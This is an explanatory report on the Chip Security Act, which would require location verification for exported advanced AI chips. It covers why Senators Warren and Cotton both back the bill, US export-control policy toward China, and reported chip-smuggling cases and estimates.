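# The Chip Security Act: Elizabeth Warren, Tom Cotton and the tracking of exported AI chips

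## What did Warren sign on to in February 2026?

The Chip Security Act (S. 1705) is a bill in the US Congress that would make the Commerce Department require checks on where advanced AI chips end up after export. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced it on 8 May 2025. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, became a cosponsor in February 2026.

The Congressional Record (2026), the official daily account of proceedings in Congress, lists Warren as a new cosponsor of the Chip Security Act on 12 February, "at the request of Mr. Cotton". She announced this on 17 February in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Joins Cotton on Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced AI Chips*, speaking as the committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. The committee handles export controls in the Senate, and the bill had been there since Cotton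 introduced it.

Warren signed on to the original text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require location verification, a way of confirming that a chip is where it should be, on every covered chip before it goes to a foreign country or changes hands inside one. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip had reached the wrong place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. Commerce could check locations itself and keep a register of chips and their users. Within a year, it would also have to study with the Defense Department whether to add safeguards. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes at length a later House version, which allows a year instead of 180 days and accepts other methods, such as on-site audits.

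As of 4 December 2026, the bill is not law. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), congressional leaders were reportedly ready to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence bill, and Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's Republican chair, had just endorsed the chip measures proposed for the NDAA.

### The cosponsors

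A senator cosponsors another senator's bill by adding their name to it as a public signal of support. Cosponsoring is not a vote, and it does not bind the senator to vote for the bill later. It also does not get the bill a hearing, because the committee's chair, who was Scott, decides what the committee takes up.

PolicyRisk's page *Chip Security Act* lists 21 cosponsors, twelve Republicans and nine Democrats. With Cotton, that makes 22 of the Senate's 100 members.

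| Date of joining | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2025 | Maggie Hassan (New Hampshire) | |
| 4 June 2025 | | Cynthia Lummis (Wyoming) |
| 16 June 2025 | Brian Schatz (Hawaii) | |
| 11 September 2025 | | Jim Banks (Indiana) |
| 30 October 2025 | | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska) |
| 4 November 2025 | Chris Coons (Delaware) | David McCormick (Pennsylvania) |
| 17 December 2025 | | Josh Hawley (Missouri) |
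| 12 February 2026 | Elizabeth Warren (Massachusetts) | |
| 26 February 2026 | | Kevin Cramer (North Dakota) |
| 13 April 2026 | Catherine Cortez Masto (Nevada) | |
| 27 April 2026 | | John Kennedy (Louisiana) |
| 11 May 2026 | | Thom Tillis (North Carolina) |
| 14 May 2026 | | Tommy Tuberville (Alabama) |
| 21 May 2026 | Angela Alsobrooks (Maryland) | |
| 2 June 2026 | Mark Kelly (Arizona), Elissa Slotkin (Michigan) | |
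| 15 June 2026 | Chuck Schumer (New York) | |
| 17 June 2026 | | Ashley Moody (Florida) |
| 18 June 2026 | | Eric Schmitt (Missouri) |
| 23 June 2026 | | Rick Scott (Florida) |

When Warren became the ninth to join, the bill already had support from both parties. Five more Democrats followed, including Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate. Warren's signature as ranking member probably reassured some colleagues, but seven more Republicans also signed over the same months, presumably for other reasons.

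### Export control in brief

An advanced AI chip is a processor built to do thousands of multiplications at once, because the arithmetic behind AI models consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia is the dominant seller, and AMD is its main American rival. AI developers wire thousands of chips together in data centres to train and run their models, so a country's supply of chips limits how much AI it can build and use.

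The US government restricts the export of AI chips mainly because the same chips serve civilian and military users. On 11 February 2026, the day before Warren joined the bill, the Senate Banking Committee's *In Responses to Warren, Trump CYBERCOM and NSA Nominee Warns About China* (2026) publicised an answer from Joshua Rudd, President Trump's nominee to lead US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. Rudd agreed that China is aggressively seeking advanced AI chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons. His answer shows that people in Trump's camp as well as among his opponents accept this premise, though a nominee's agreement with a senator during confirmation is not strong evidence about Chinese weapons programmes.

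The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises export controls on "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules, decides licence applications together with other departments, and investigates violations. An export licence permits a specific deal, covering the product, quantity, buyer and use, and often has conditions attached. BIS also announces in advance whether it will presume approval, judge case by case, or presume denial for whole types of application. Much of the dispute over China is about which of these policies should apply to which chip.

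US export controls still apply after the first sale. If a company in Malaysia sends its chips on to China, that is a reexport, while passing them to another user inside Malaysia is an in-country transfer. Either can require an American licence, even for a chip that was made in Taiwan and never entered the United States, because US rules also cover foreign-made products that depend on certain American technology.

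BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered classes, and two of them account for most of what the Chip Security Act would cover. Class 3A090 is for the chips themselves, and 4A090 is for computers and other products that contain them, such as a server with eight Nvidia chips. The bill would also cover 3A001.z and 4A003.z, which are for products that BIS already controlled for other reasons but that also meet the AI-chip thresholds, and any similar classes that later replace these four.

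The main threshold in 3A090 is a score that BIS calls total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

The class includes any chip with a score of at least 4,800, and any chip with a score of at least 1,600 that also reaches 5.92 points per square millimetre of chip area. The density test covers small but efficient chips, which a buyer could otherwise combine in larger numbers to get the same computing power. A lower tier of the class covers some weaker chips. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the China dispute, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16), more than three times the main threshold.

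### Which chips China can buy

The US first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. BIS presumed it would deny export licenses for chips above the main threshold, which in practice came close to a ban. Nvidia responded with weaker models for the Chinese market. One, the H20, scored about 2,370, just under a 2,400 cut-off in the lower tier. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted its sale anyway in April 2025, then reversed itself three months later.

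The bigger change concerned the H200. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS followed with a rule that replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualifies, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, exceeds the limits, with its B200 chip scoring around 36,000 and moving 8,000 gigabytes per second. The rule also attaches conditions to these sales. For example, an independent laboratory in the US must test the chips, and a seller's shipments of a given chip to China may not exceed half of what it ships to American customers.

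That remained the position on 4 December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, described the H200 as open to sale case by case, while Congress prepared to bar Blackwell-class chips by statute for at least 18 months. A statute would matter because the existing bar on Blackwell is a licensing policy, which the administration could relax without a vote in Congress, as it did for the H200.

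Members of Congress had reacted quickly to the H200 decision. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reported that in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a separate bill that would write licence requirements for chips into law and let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it as a limit on the president's freedom to act. The bill did not ban the H200 outright, though Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said he wished it had. Republicans on the committee voted down an amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security.

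The number of chips that have reached China under the new policy is less clear than the number BIS has approved. Records the House committee released on 19 November 2026 show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". All four Chinese companies the committee singled out are on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged military backing, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026).

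Deliveries lagged far behind. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal" so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Part of the delay came from Beijing, which has its own import licensing. China approved the first H200 deliveries only in August, to ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent, another large Chinese internet company. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. The figure of 879,000 is therefore the number of chips Washington was willing to permit, not the number running in Chinese data centres.

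It also leaves open how closely BIS examined each case. Three people told the news site The Information that Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). If they are right, the "case by case" review was less strict than the phrase suggests.

The administration has not settled on a direction. Citing unnamed sources, Caputo and Curi (2026) reported in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* that Trump had approved new curbs three times and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had stalled them. Later in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

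The Chip Security Act would not resolve that dispute, because it does not ban any chips or change licensing policy. As Cotton introduced it, the bill exempts no destination, so an H200 that BIS had licensed for a buyer in China would need location verification, as would one bound for Malaysia. A senator could therefore support the bill whether they wanted to stop H200 sales altogether or expand them.

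## Why did Warren and Cotton back the same bill?

Warren and Cotton both want to keep advanced AI chips out of China, and both think the US government stops too little of the smuggling. They differ on what should happen once the government can check where chips are. Cotton expects the checks to let American companies sell more chips to more countries. Warren presents the checks as a way to catch smugglers, and most of her other work on chips has aimed to restrict sales.

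### Cotton's case

Cotton chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee and takes a hard line on China, but his argument for the bill is partly commercial. One reason to limit chip sales to a country like Malaysia is that the chips might end up in China. That reason would weaken if exporters could show that their chips had stayed there. Cotton said in his office's May 2025 release announcing the bill, *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries* (2025), that the US could then "continue to expand access to U.S. technology without compromising our national security".

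Cotton pressed the Commerce Department to act before the bill passed. In a letter of 14 October 2025, he asked it to investigate the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and its ties to American chip companies (Cotton, 2025). In a second letter, dated 30 October, he proposed testing anti-diversion software and firmware in Malaysia (Sen. Tom Cotton's office, 2025). Willing companies would install it on the chips they shipped there, and American and Malaysian officials would move those shipments through customs faster. Cotton expected this to bring American companies more business in South-East Asia, since Malaysia wants to become a regional hub for data centres.

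The Malaysian proposal shows how Cotton thinks the bargain would work, with exporters accepting checks in return for easier trade. The checks would have to be good enough to justify that, and he does not claim they would be perfect. In March 2026 he wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick again, this time with Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsors the House version of the bill. In *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick* (2026), from Sen. Tom Cotton's office, they concede that "no tool is foolproof" but argue that new methods would let companies "sell their products with greater peace of mind and open new markets". They ask Lutnick to start requiring technical safeguards against diversion without waiting for Congress.

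Cotton's commercial argument does not extend to selling more chips to China. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the tracking bill, quotes him as saying that keeping advanced chips from China "isn't about business, it's a national security issue". In December 2025 he cosponsored a separate bill, described by Sen. Pete Ricketts's office in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025). For at least 30 months, it would make Commerce refuse licences to export to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea any chip more powerful than those it then licensed for them. Cotton said this would write the administration's existing policy into law. Within days Trump changed the policy by opening H200 sales to China, which the bill would have blocked.

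Cotton's tone towards the administration has changed since his 2025 letters, in which he presented his proposals as help for Trump's own policy. In November 2026, Nvidia's board began investigating whether foreign intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, after reports of a suspected Chinese operation involving a personal relationship. Trump defended Huang and pushed for his reinstatement. Cotton responded that he had "warned the administration from the start" about China getting chips through smuggling and remote access, and that Huang's return had not resolved the matter, according to Political Wire's *Tom Cotton Says ‘Congress Has Much to Investigate’* (2026). The October 2025 letters support his claim about smuggling, at least. On 3 December he told CNBC that he would follow an investigation into Nvidia's China sales even if it led to the Trump administration, according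 to Raw Story's *'Wow': CNBC host stunned as GOP Senator vows 'vital' new probe* (2026).

### Warren's case

Warren had blamed corporate lobbying for weak export controls a year before she joined Cotton's bill. In February 2025, before the Senate confirmed Lutnick, she and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wrote to him about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose latest model was more capable than many Americans had expected. The Washington Post's *Senators urge tougher chip controls to stymie Chinese AI advance* (2025) quotes them as calling DeepSeek "an export control failure". They said "multiple administrations" had failed to update and enforce the rules "at the behest of corporate interests", so their criticism covered Biden as well as Trump.

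According to the Senate Banking Committee, they wanted Lutnick to restrict the H20, clamp down on smuggling and strengthen the AI diffusion rule, a Biden-era regulation that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Commerce instead announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the diffusion rule, and in July the administration let H20 sales resume. Warren objected that American companies "should not be helping the PRC harness the technology" to the detriment of US security, as Borter (2025) reports in *Nvidia’s AI Chip Sales to China Criticized by Sen. Warren*.

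The H200 decision gave Warren a stronger example. In a letter of 12 December 2025, published by the committee's Democrats, she and six colleagues pointed out that Trump had announced the decision hours after the Justice Department publicised a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips to China (Senate Banking Committee (2025)).

Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks then used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to demand the administration's records on the decision. She used it again in July 2026 to demand records on how the administration had enforced its chip controls, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026).

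Warren became a cosponsor of Cotton's Chip Security Act on 12 February 2026, in the middle of this campaign. Two days earlier she had met Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and an advocate of tighter chip controls. After the meeting she told reporters that she and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, planned a bill to ban the sale of certain AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). The timing suggests that she saw tracking as an addition to a sales ban rather than a substitute for one.

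Between those two dates, Warren publicised written answers from Joshua Rudd, the Cyber Command nominee. They supported her more on China's military interest in chips than on Nvidia and the administration. She asked whether it would hurt the US military if chip companies put access to China's market ahead of American customers. According to the Senate Banking Committee release, Rudd replied that this could impair procurement but that he was "not aware of this occurring". When she asked whether China's access to H200s was a vulnerability, he spoke about keeping pace with industry and did not answer yes or no.

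Warren's statement on the Chip Security Act was narrower than her case against Nvidia. In the Senate Banking Committee release of 17 February, she called the bill "a commonsense fix to the long-standing challenges of chip smuggling" that would keep enforcement officials "one step ahead of smugglers". She did not mention Nvidia or the H200.

Warren was much blunter when Huang testified to the Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. She said the main questions were how he had raised Nvidia's profits at the expense of national security and why the government had allowed it. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) also records her accusing Huang of lying to the public and investors. These are Warren's allegations. *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (IANS, 2026) noted in November that no finding had established that Huang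 knowingly helped Chinese intelligence.

Warren's shortest description of the tracking bill, which Faisal quotes without saying where or when she gave it, is that exported chips should be "tagged" to show which country they end up in. The remark was the last part of a summary of three bills, and the other two would restrict sales of chips and of chipmaking equipment to China. It describes the Chip Security Act only loosely, because the bill covers only certain classes of advanced chips and the computers that contain them, does not require a physical tag, and deals with who has a chip as well as which country it is in.

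### Do they want the same outcome?

Warren and Cotton largely agree on China. Both have backed legislation that would stop the administration from selling China the most powerful chips. They differ on the rest of the world, as their responses to the same criminal case showed in March 2026. US prosecutors had charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to China.

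Cotton and Huizenga responded by asking Lutnick to require technical safeguards, and added that the US needed to "export chips at scale". Warren and Banks asked him to suspend Nvidia's export licences for China and for intermediaries in South-East Asia, as described in Tom's Hardware's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. The requests are compatible in principle, since Commerce could suspend suspicious buyers' licences and track everyone else's chips, but they reflect different views of how much trade is desirable.

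In a July 2025 letter, Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, warned against American companies moving their AI computing abroad. They wrote that the US has an advantage over China in its abundance of computing infrastructure, and that this advantage "should remain at home" (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). If an American company filled a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips and none of them ever reached China, that would be a success by Cotton's reasoning, but by the letter's reasoning the company would still have moved part of an American advantage overseas.

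The text of the bill is closer to Cotton's position on this point. It opens with a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. This section states that security mechanisms may help detect smuggling and so allow "increased flexibility in export controls", with "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners. It also calls for American technology to be the foundation of AI worldwide.

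A later provision would require Commerce to report to Congress on new security mechanisms within two years of the bill becoming law, and then annually for three years. Each report would include any recommendations for more flexibility about which countries can receive chips that have suitable mechanisms. Cotton's office described this as a duty to recommend "how to make export controls more flexible". That is somewhat stronger than the text, because the word "any" allows Commerce to recommend nothing. A recommendation would also not change the rules by itself.

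The version that Warren cosponsored sets a further condition. The recommendations would concern chips that meet the *secondary* requirements, which are extra safeguards that Commerce might add after its first-year study, so location verification alone would not be enough. A June 2026 House amendment (House Rules Committee, 2026) keeps the duty to report any such recommendations but refers simply to chips with "chip security mechanisms", which would make it easier for Commerce to offer looser controls in return for location checks.

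Warren does not appear to have endorsed this part of the bill in her own words, although she backed the bill as a whole. Her February release includes the argument for wider sales only in a quotation from Cotton, which his office had first published nine months earlier. Her own sentences in the release are about smuggling and enforcement. Given her letters on South-East Asia and on keeping computing in the United States, she would probably resist many of the recommendations that Cotton hopes for.

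They can leave that argument for later because both could use the information. If the checks showed that nearly all the chips in Malaysia were where they should be, Cotton would have a better case for larger shipments. If thousands were missing, Warren would have a better case for suspending licences.

A harder problem for Warren is that the bill relies on the department she accuses of failing. Commerce would decide which ways of verifying location are "feasible and appropriate", and it would be allowed, but not required, to check chips itself. In June 2026 Warren and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said that Commerce's failure to update its rules might have let advanced chips flow to companies with headquarters in China. They argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Kim Statement on Trump Administration Failure* that Commerce could close the gap that same day by issuing clear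 guidance. A statute would at least oblige Commerce to require some form of location verification and to report to Congress, but it could not make the department enforce the requirement vigorously.

### The White House's position

The Trump administration has supported the idea of location verification, but it does not appear to have said publicly whether it supports this bill. In its AI Action Plan, a set of policy recommendations from July 2025, it told Commerce, the White House's science office and the National Security Council to work with industry to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features on advanced ..." (quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *White House Calls for New Chip Equipment Controls Creative Enforcement*, 2025). The aim was to make sure the chips were not in "countries of concern".

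Cotton and Huizenga have both used this passage to promote the bill. Cotton wrote to Lutnick in October 2025 that Congress was working to "codify President Trump's directives". That is a generous reading of the plan, which asked agencies to *explore* location verification, whereas the bill would require it. Cotton had also introduced his bill two months before the plan came out. Huizenga said in March 2026 that the House version "directly supports" the plan and had benefited from the administration's technical assistance, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. Technical assistance is weak evidence of support, though, because federal agencies routinely help Congress draft bills without endorsing them.

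Officials accept that the bill addresses a real problem. The March letter from Sen. Tom Cotton's office quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, as saying that his agency catches significant smuggling but fears that this is "just the tip of the iceberg". It also quotes testimony from David Peters, the Commerce official in charge of export enforcement, that chip smuggling "is going on" and is among his top priorities. Neither official mentions compulsory location checks in the quoted remarks.

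Supporters have some reason for caution, because the administration has opposed other chip bills. David Sacks of the White House opposed the House bill on blocking licences. Faisal reports that the White House also backed Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 to remove a version of Warren and Banks's GAIN AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American buyers priority for chips. Both measures would have constrained sales more directly than location checks would, so the White House may not treat this bill the same way. In late November 2026, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* said Trump might still press Republicans to abandon tighter chip controls, but that the legislation might have enough votes to override a veto.

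## How do restricted AI chips reach China?

Most smuggled AI chips appear to be exported legally at first. A company in South-East Asia buys Nvidia servers and then reexports them to China without a licence. The Chip Security Act mainly targets these reexports.

Nvidia usually sells its chips to companies such as Super Micro and Dell, not to the final owner. These companies build the chips into servers and sell those on, sometimes through several layers of distributors. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the law gives these companies little reason to check where the chips end up. An exporter commits a crime only by breaking the rules wilfully, so a company that asks fewer questions runs less legal risk. Nvidia has said that illicit trade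 "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit", and heavy smuggling could lead BIS to restrict sales to more countries.

### How a diversion works

Grunewald and Fist retell a case, first reported by The Information, in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips for $120 million. The H100 is the H200's predecessor, and US rules barred it from China at the time. The scheme went as follows:

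1. The Chinese company placed its order with a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a Malaysian shell company to hide where the buyer came from.
2. The broker helped give the shell company a website and an email address, so that it looked like a real local business.
3. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre and kept the chips there, in case Nvidia sent inspectors.
4. Some weeks later, the chips left the data centre for China.

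The rented space was a sensible precaution. The order was so large that it triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

Other smugglers label the boxes as tea or toys, or send servers to Hong Kong and then across the border to Shenzhen. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but investigators can need years to expose one. Once the chips are in China, dealers can sell them openly, because Chinese law does not forbid it. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States, but Epoch AI puts the resale price at up to twice what the server maker charged.

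A location check could detect this scheme once the chips leave the Malaysian data centre. A single check on delivery would find nothing wrong, because the chips would still be at their declared location. They would stop responding once someone unplugged them, and if they came back online in Shenzhen, a later check could show that they were too far from Malaysia. A missing response would not prove smuggling, since a chip may be broken or in storage, but it would give officials a reason to visit. Location checks would not reveal who really owns the shell company, or detect a Chinese company that left the chips in Malaysia and used them over the internet.

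CNAS describes a second, more elaborate route, in which smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large numbers of chips directly from server makers or chip makers, and send only some of them to China. An inspector who visits the company will find a working data centre with real customers. To discover the diversion, the inspector would have to count the chips and compare the total with the company's purchases.

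### How many chips have smugglers moved?

The most frequently quoted estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. It comes from Grunewald and Fist, who give a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Nobody has the data to count smuggled chips, so they broke each smuggling route into factors, such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each one sells in a year, and used news reports to give every factor a plausible range. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges to calculate possible totals, about half of which were above 140,000.

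Some of the evidence behind the ranges is thin. On three Chinese websites, for example, Grunewald and Fist found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had an average of about 1,200 chips, and those selling individual chips had about 400. Applied to every listing, those averages give a total of about 98,000 chips (57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400). But few sellers stated their stock, and some of the listings were probably fake. Grunewald and Fist treat the listings as evidence that a market exists, and warn against using them to estimate its size.

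Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. Its central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Smuggled chips would make up about a third of the AI computing power in China at the central estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

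Epoch AI reached this number from two directions and blended the results. One method starts from known allegations of diversion:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The last term, the share of smuggling that is discovered, affects the estimate most and is largely a guess. Epoch AI assumes that this share is between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The actual total is ten times what investigators and journalists have found if the share is 10%, but only a quarter larger if it is 80%. This method gave a central estimate of 530,000.

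The other method starts from the Chinese market. It multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. This gave an estimate of 700,000 chips, with an even wider range.

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% range) | H100-equivalents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
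| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | Total to end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

The table uses Epoch AI's comparison, which puts the CNAS figure at 136,000 instead of the rounded 140,000. The two estimates are fairly close for 2024. Most of the jump from 140,000 to 660,000 comes from adding another year and from counting each newer, faster chip as more than one H100.

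The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Epoch AI took much of its market method from Grunewald and Fist. A third estimate, by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total through the end of 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it also builds on the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's count of known allegations adds up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, but roughly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed. If either turned out to be much smaller than alleged, the estimate would fall.

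Smuggling may also have slowed since 2025. Epoch AI notes that the US has officially loosened its export controls and that investigators have disrupted several large operations, but it does not claim to know the net effect.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's range is a lot of computing power, so smuggling seems to have been a serious leak in the controls. The estimates don't show whether it has been a bigger source of chips for China than legal sales. Grunewald and Fist see this uncertainty as a reason for location verification, since regular location checks would show how many chips had gone missing.

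### Super Micro

The Super Micro indictment, which a court in New York unsealed on 19 March 2026, charges Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who worked for it as a contractor.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that Liaw and Chang got a company in South-East Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly wrote false records so that Super Micro's compliance staff would approve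 the orders.

The figure usually cited for the case, about $2.5 billion, is the value of the servers Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025, not of those that prosecutors say reached China. The only total prosecutors give for diverted servers is at least $510 million, for a few weeks in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered in this way went to China, so Epoch AI's model assumes that smugglers diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth.

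The alleged cover-up shows that a visit to a warehouse can prove little. The defendants had thousands of non-working replicas of Super Micro's servers made and put them where Company-1 was supposed to be storing the real ones. Some were on display for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker loosened serial-number labels with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas, and surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun lied to a Commerce officer during the inspection, according to the indictment as summarised in AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

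A location check would have been harder to fool than an inspector reading labels, because a dummy server has no working chip to reply. But Company-1 claimed its servers were in storage, where servers are normally switched off. It could have blamed this for the missing replies unless the rules required owners to switch their chips on by some deadline.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. His plea does not convict his co-defendants, Liaw and Chang. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when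 the charges became public. Supermicro is not a defendant, as it said the same day in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026).

In a related case, Taiwan indicted nine people in August 2026 who allegedly helped forge documents to hide illegal server exports to China. They include a senior manager at Nvidia and two Super Micro employees, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes the news site Ars Technica. If the charges are true, employees of both the chip maker and the server maker helped the scheme.

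### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that Cotton asked Commerce to investigate in October 2025, may be an example of restricted chips reaching China through a real business. The suspicion rests largely on chips that are unaccounted for. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference is about 50,000 chips, mostly from the Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI, which drew on reporting by Bloomberg.

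The chips missing from the inventory could be in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not catalogue. Epoch AI includes them in its list of alleged diversions, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

US authorities opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, well before Cotton's letter. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, and the next month Nvidia stopped selling to it. American and Singaporean officials also inspected a site and interviewed Megaspeed's then chief executive. The Commerce and Justice departments disclosed this on 17 November 2026, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce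 had paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request.

On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed, several affiliates and a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba to its Entity List (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Exporters need a licence to send a listed company anything that US export rules cover, and BIS will refuse applications by default. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the rule does not state that any diversion took place.

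Prosecutors had not announced charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Megaspeed says that it takes export law seriously and that it cooperated with the inspections. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

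The Chip Security Act is supposed to produce information like the census routinely. Two years after the investigation began, the authorities have not said publicly where the missing chips are. Regular location checks might not have found them, but could have shown which chips stopped responding and when.

### DeepSeek

The evidence about DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that Warren and Hawley called an export control failure, concerns a user of chips rather than a supplier. In April 2025, the bipartisan House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded that DeepSeek appeared to rely on Nvidia chips, reportedly including tens of thousands that the US restricted from sale to China. The committee can investigate and publish findings but cannot convict anyone, and it relied on outside estimates for the number of chips.

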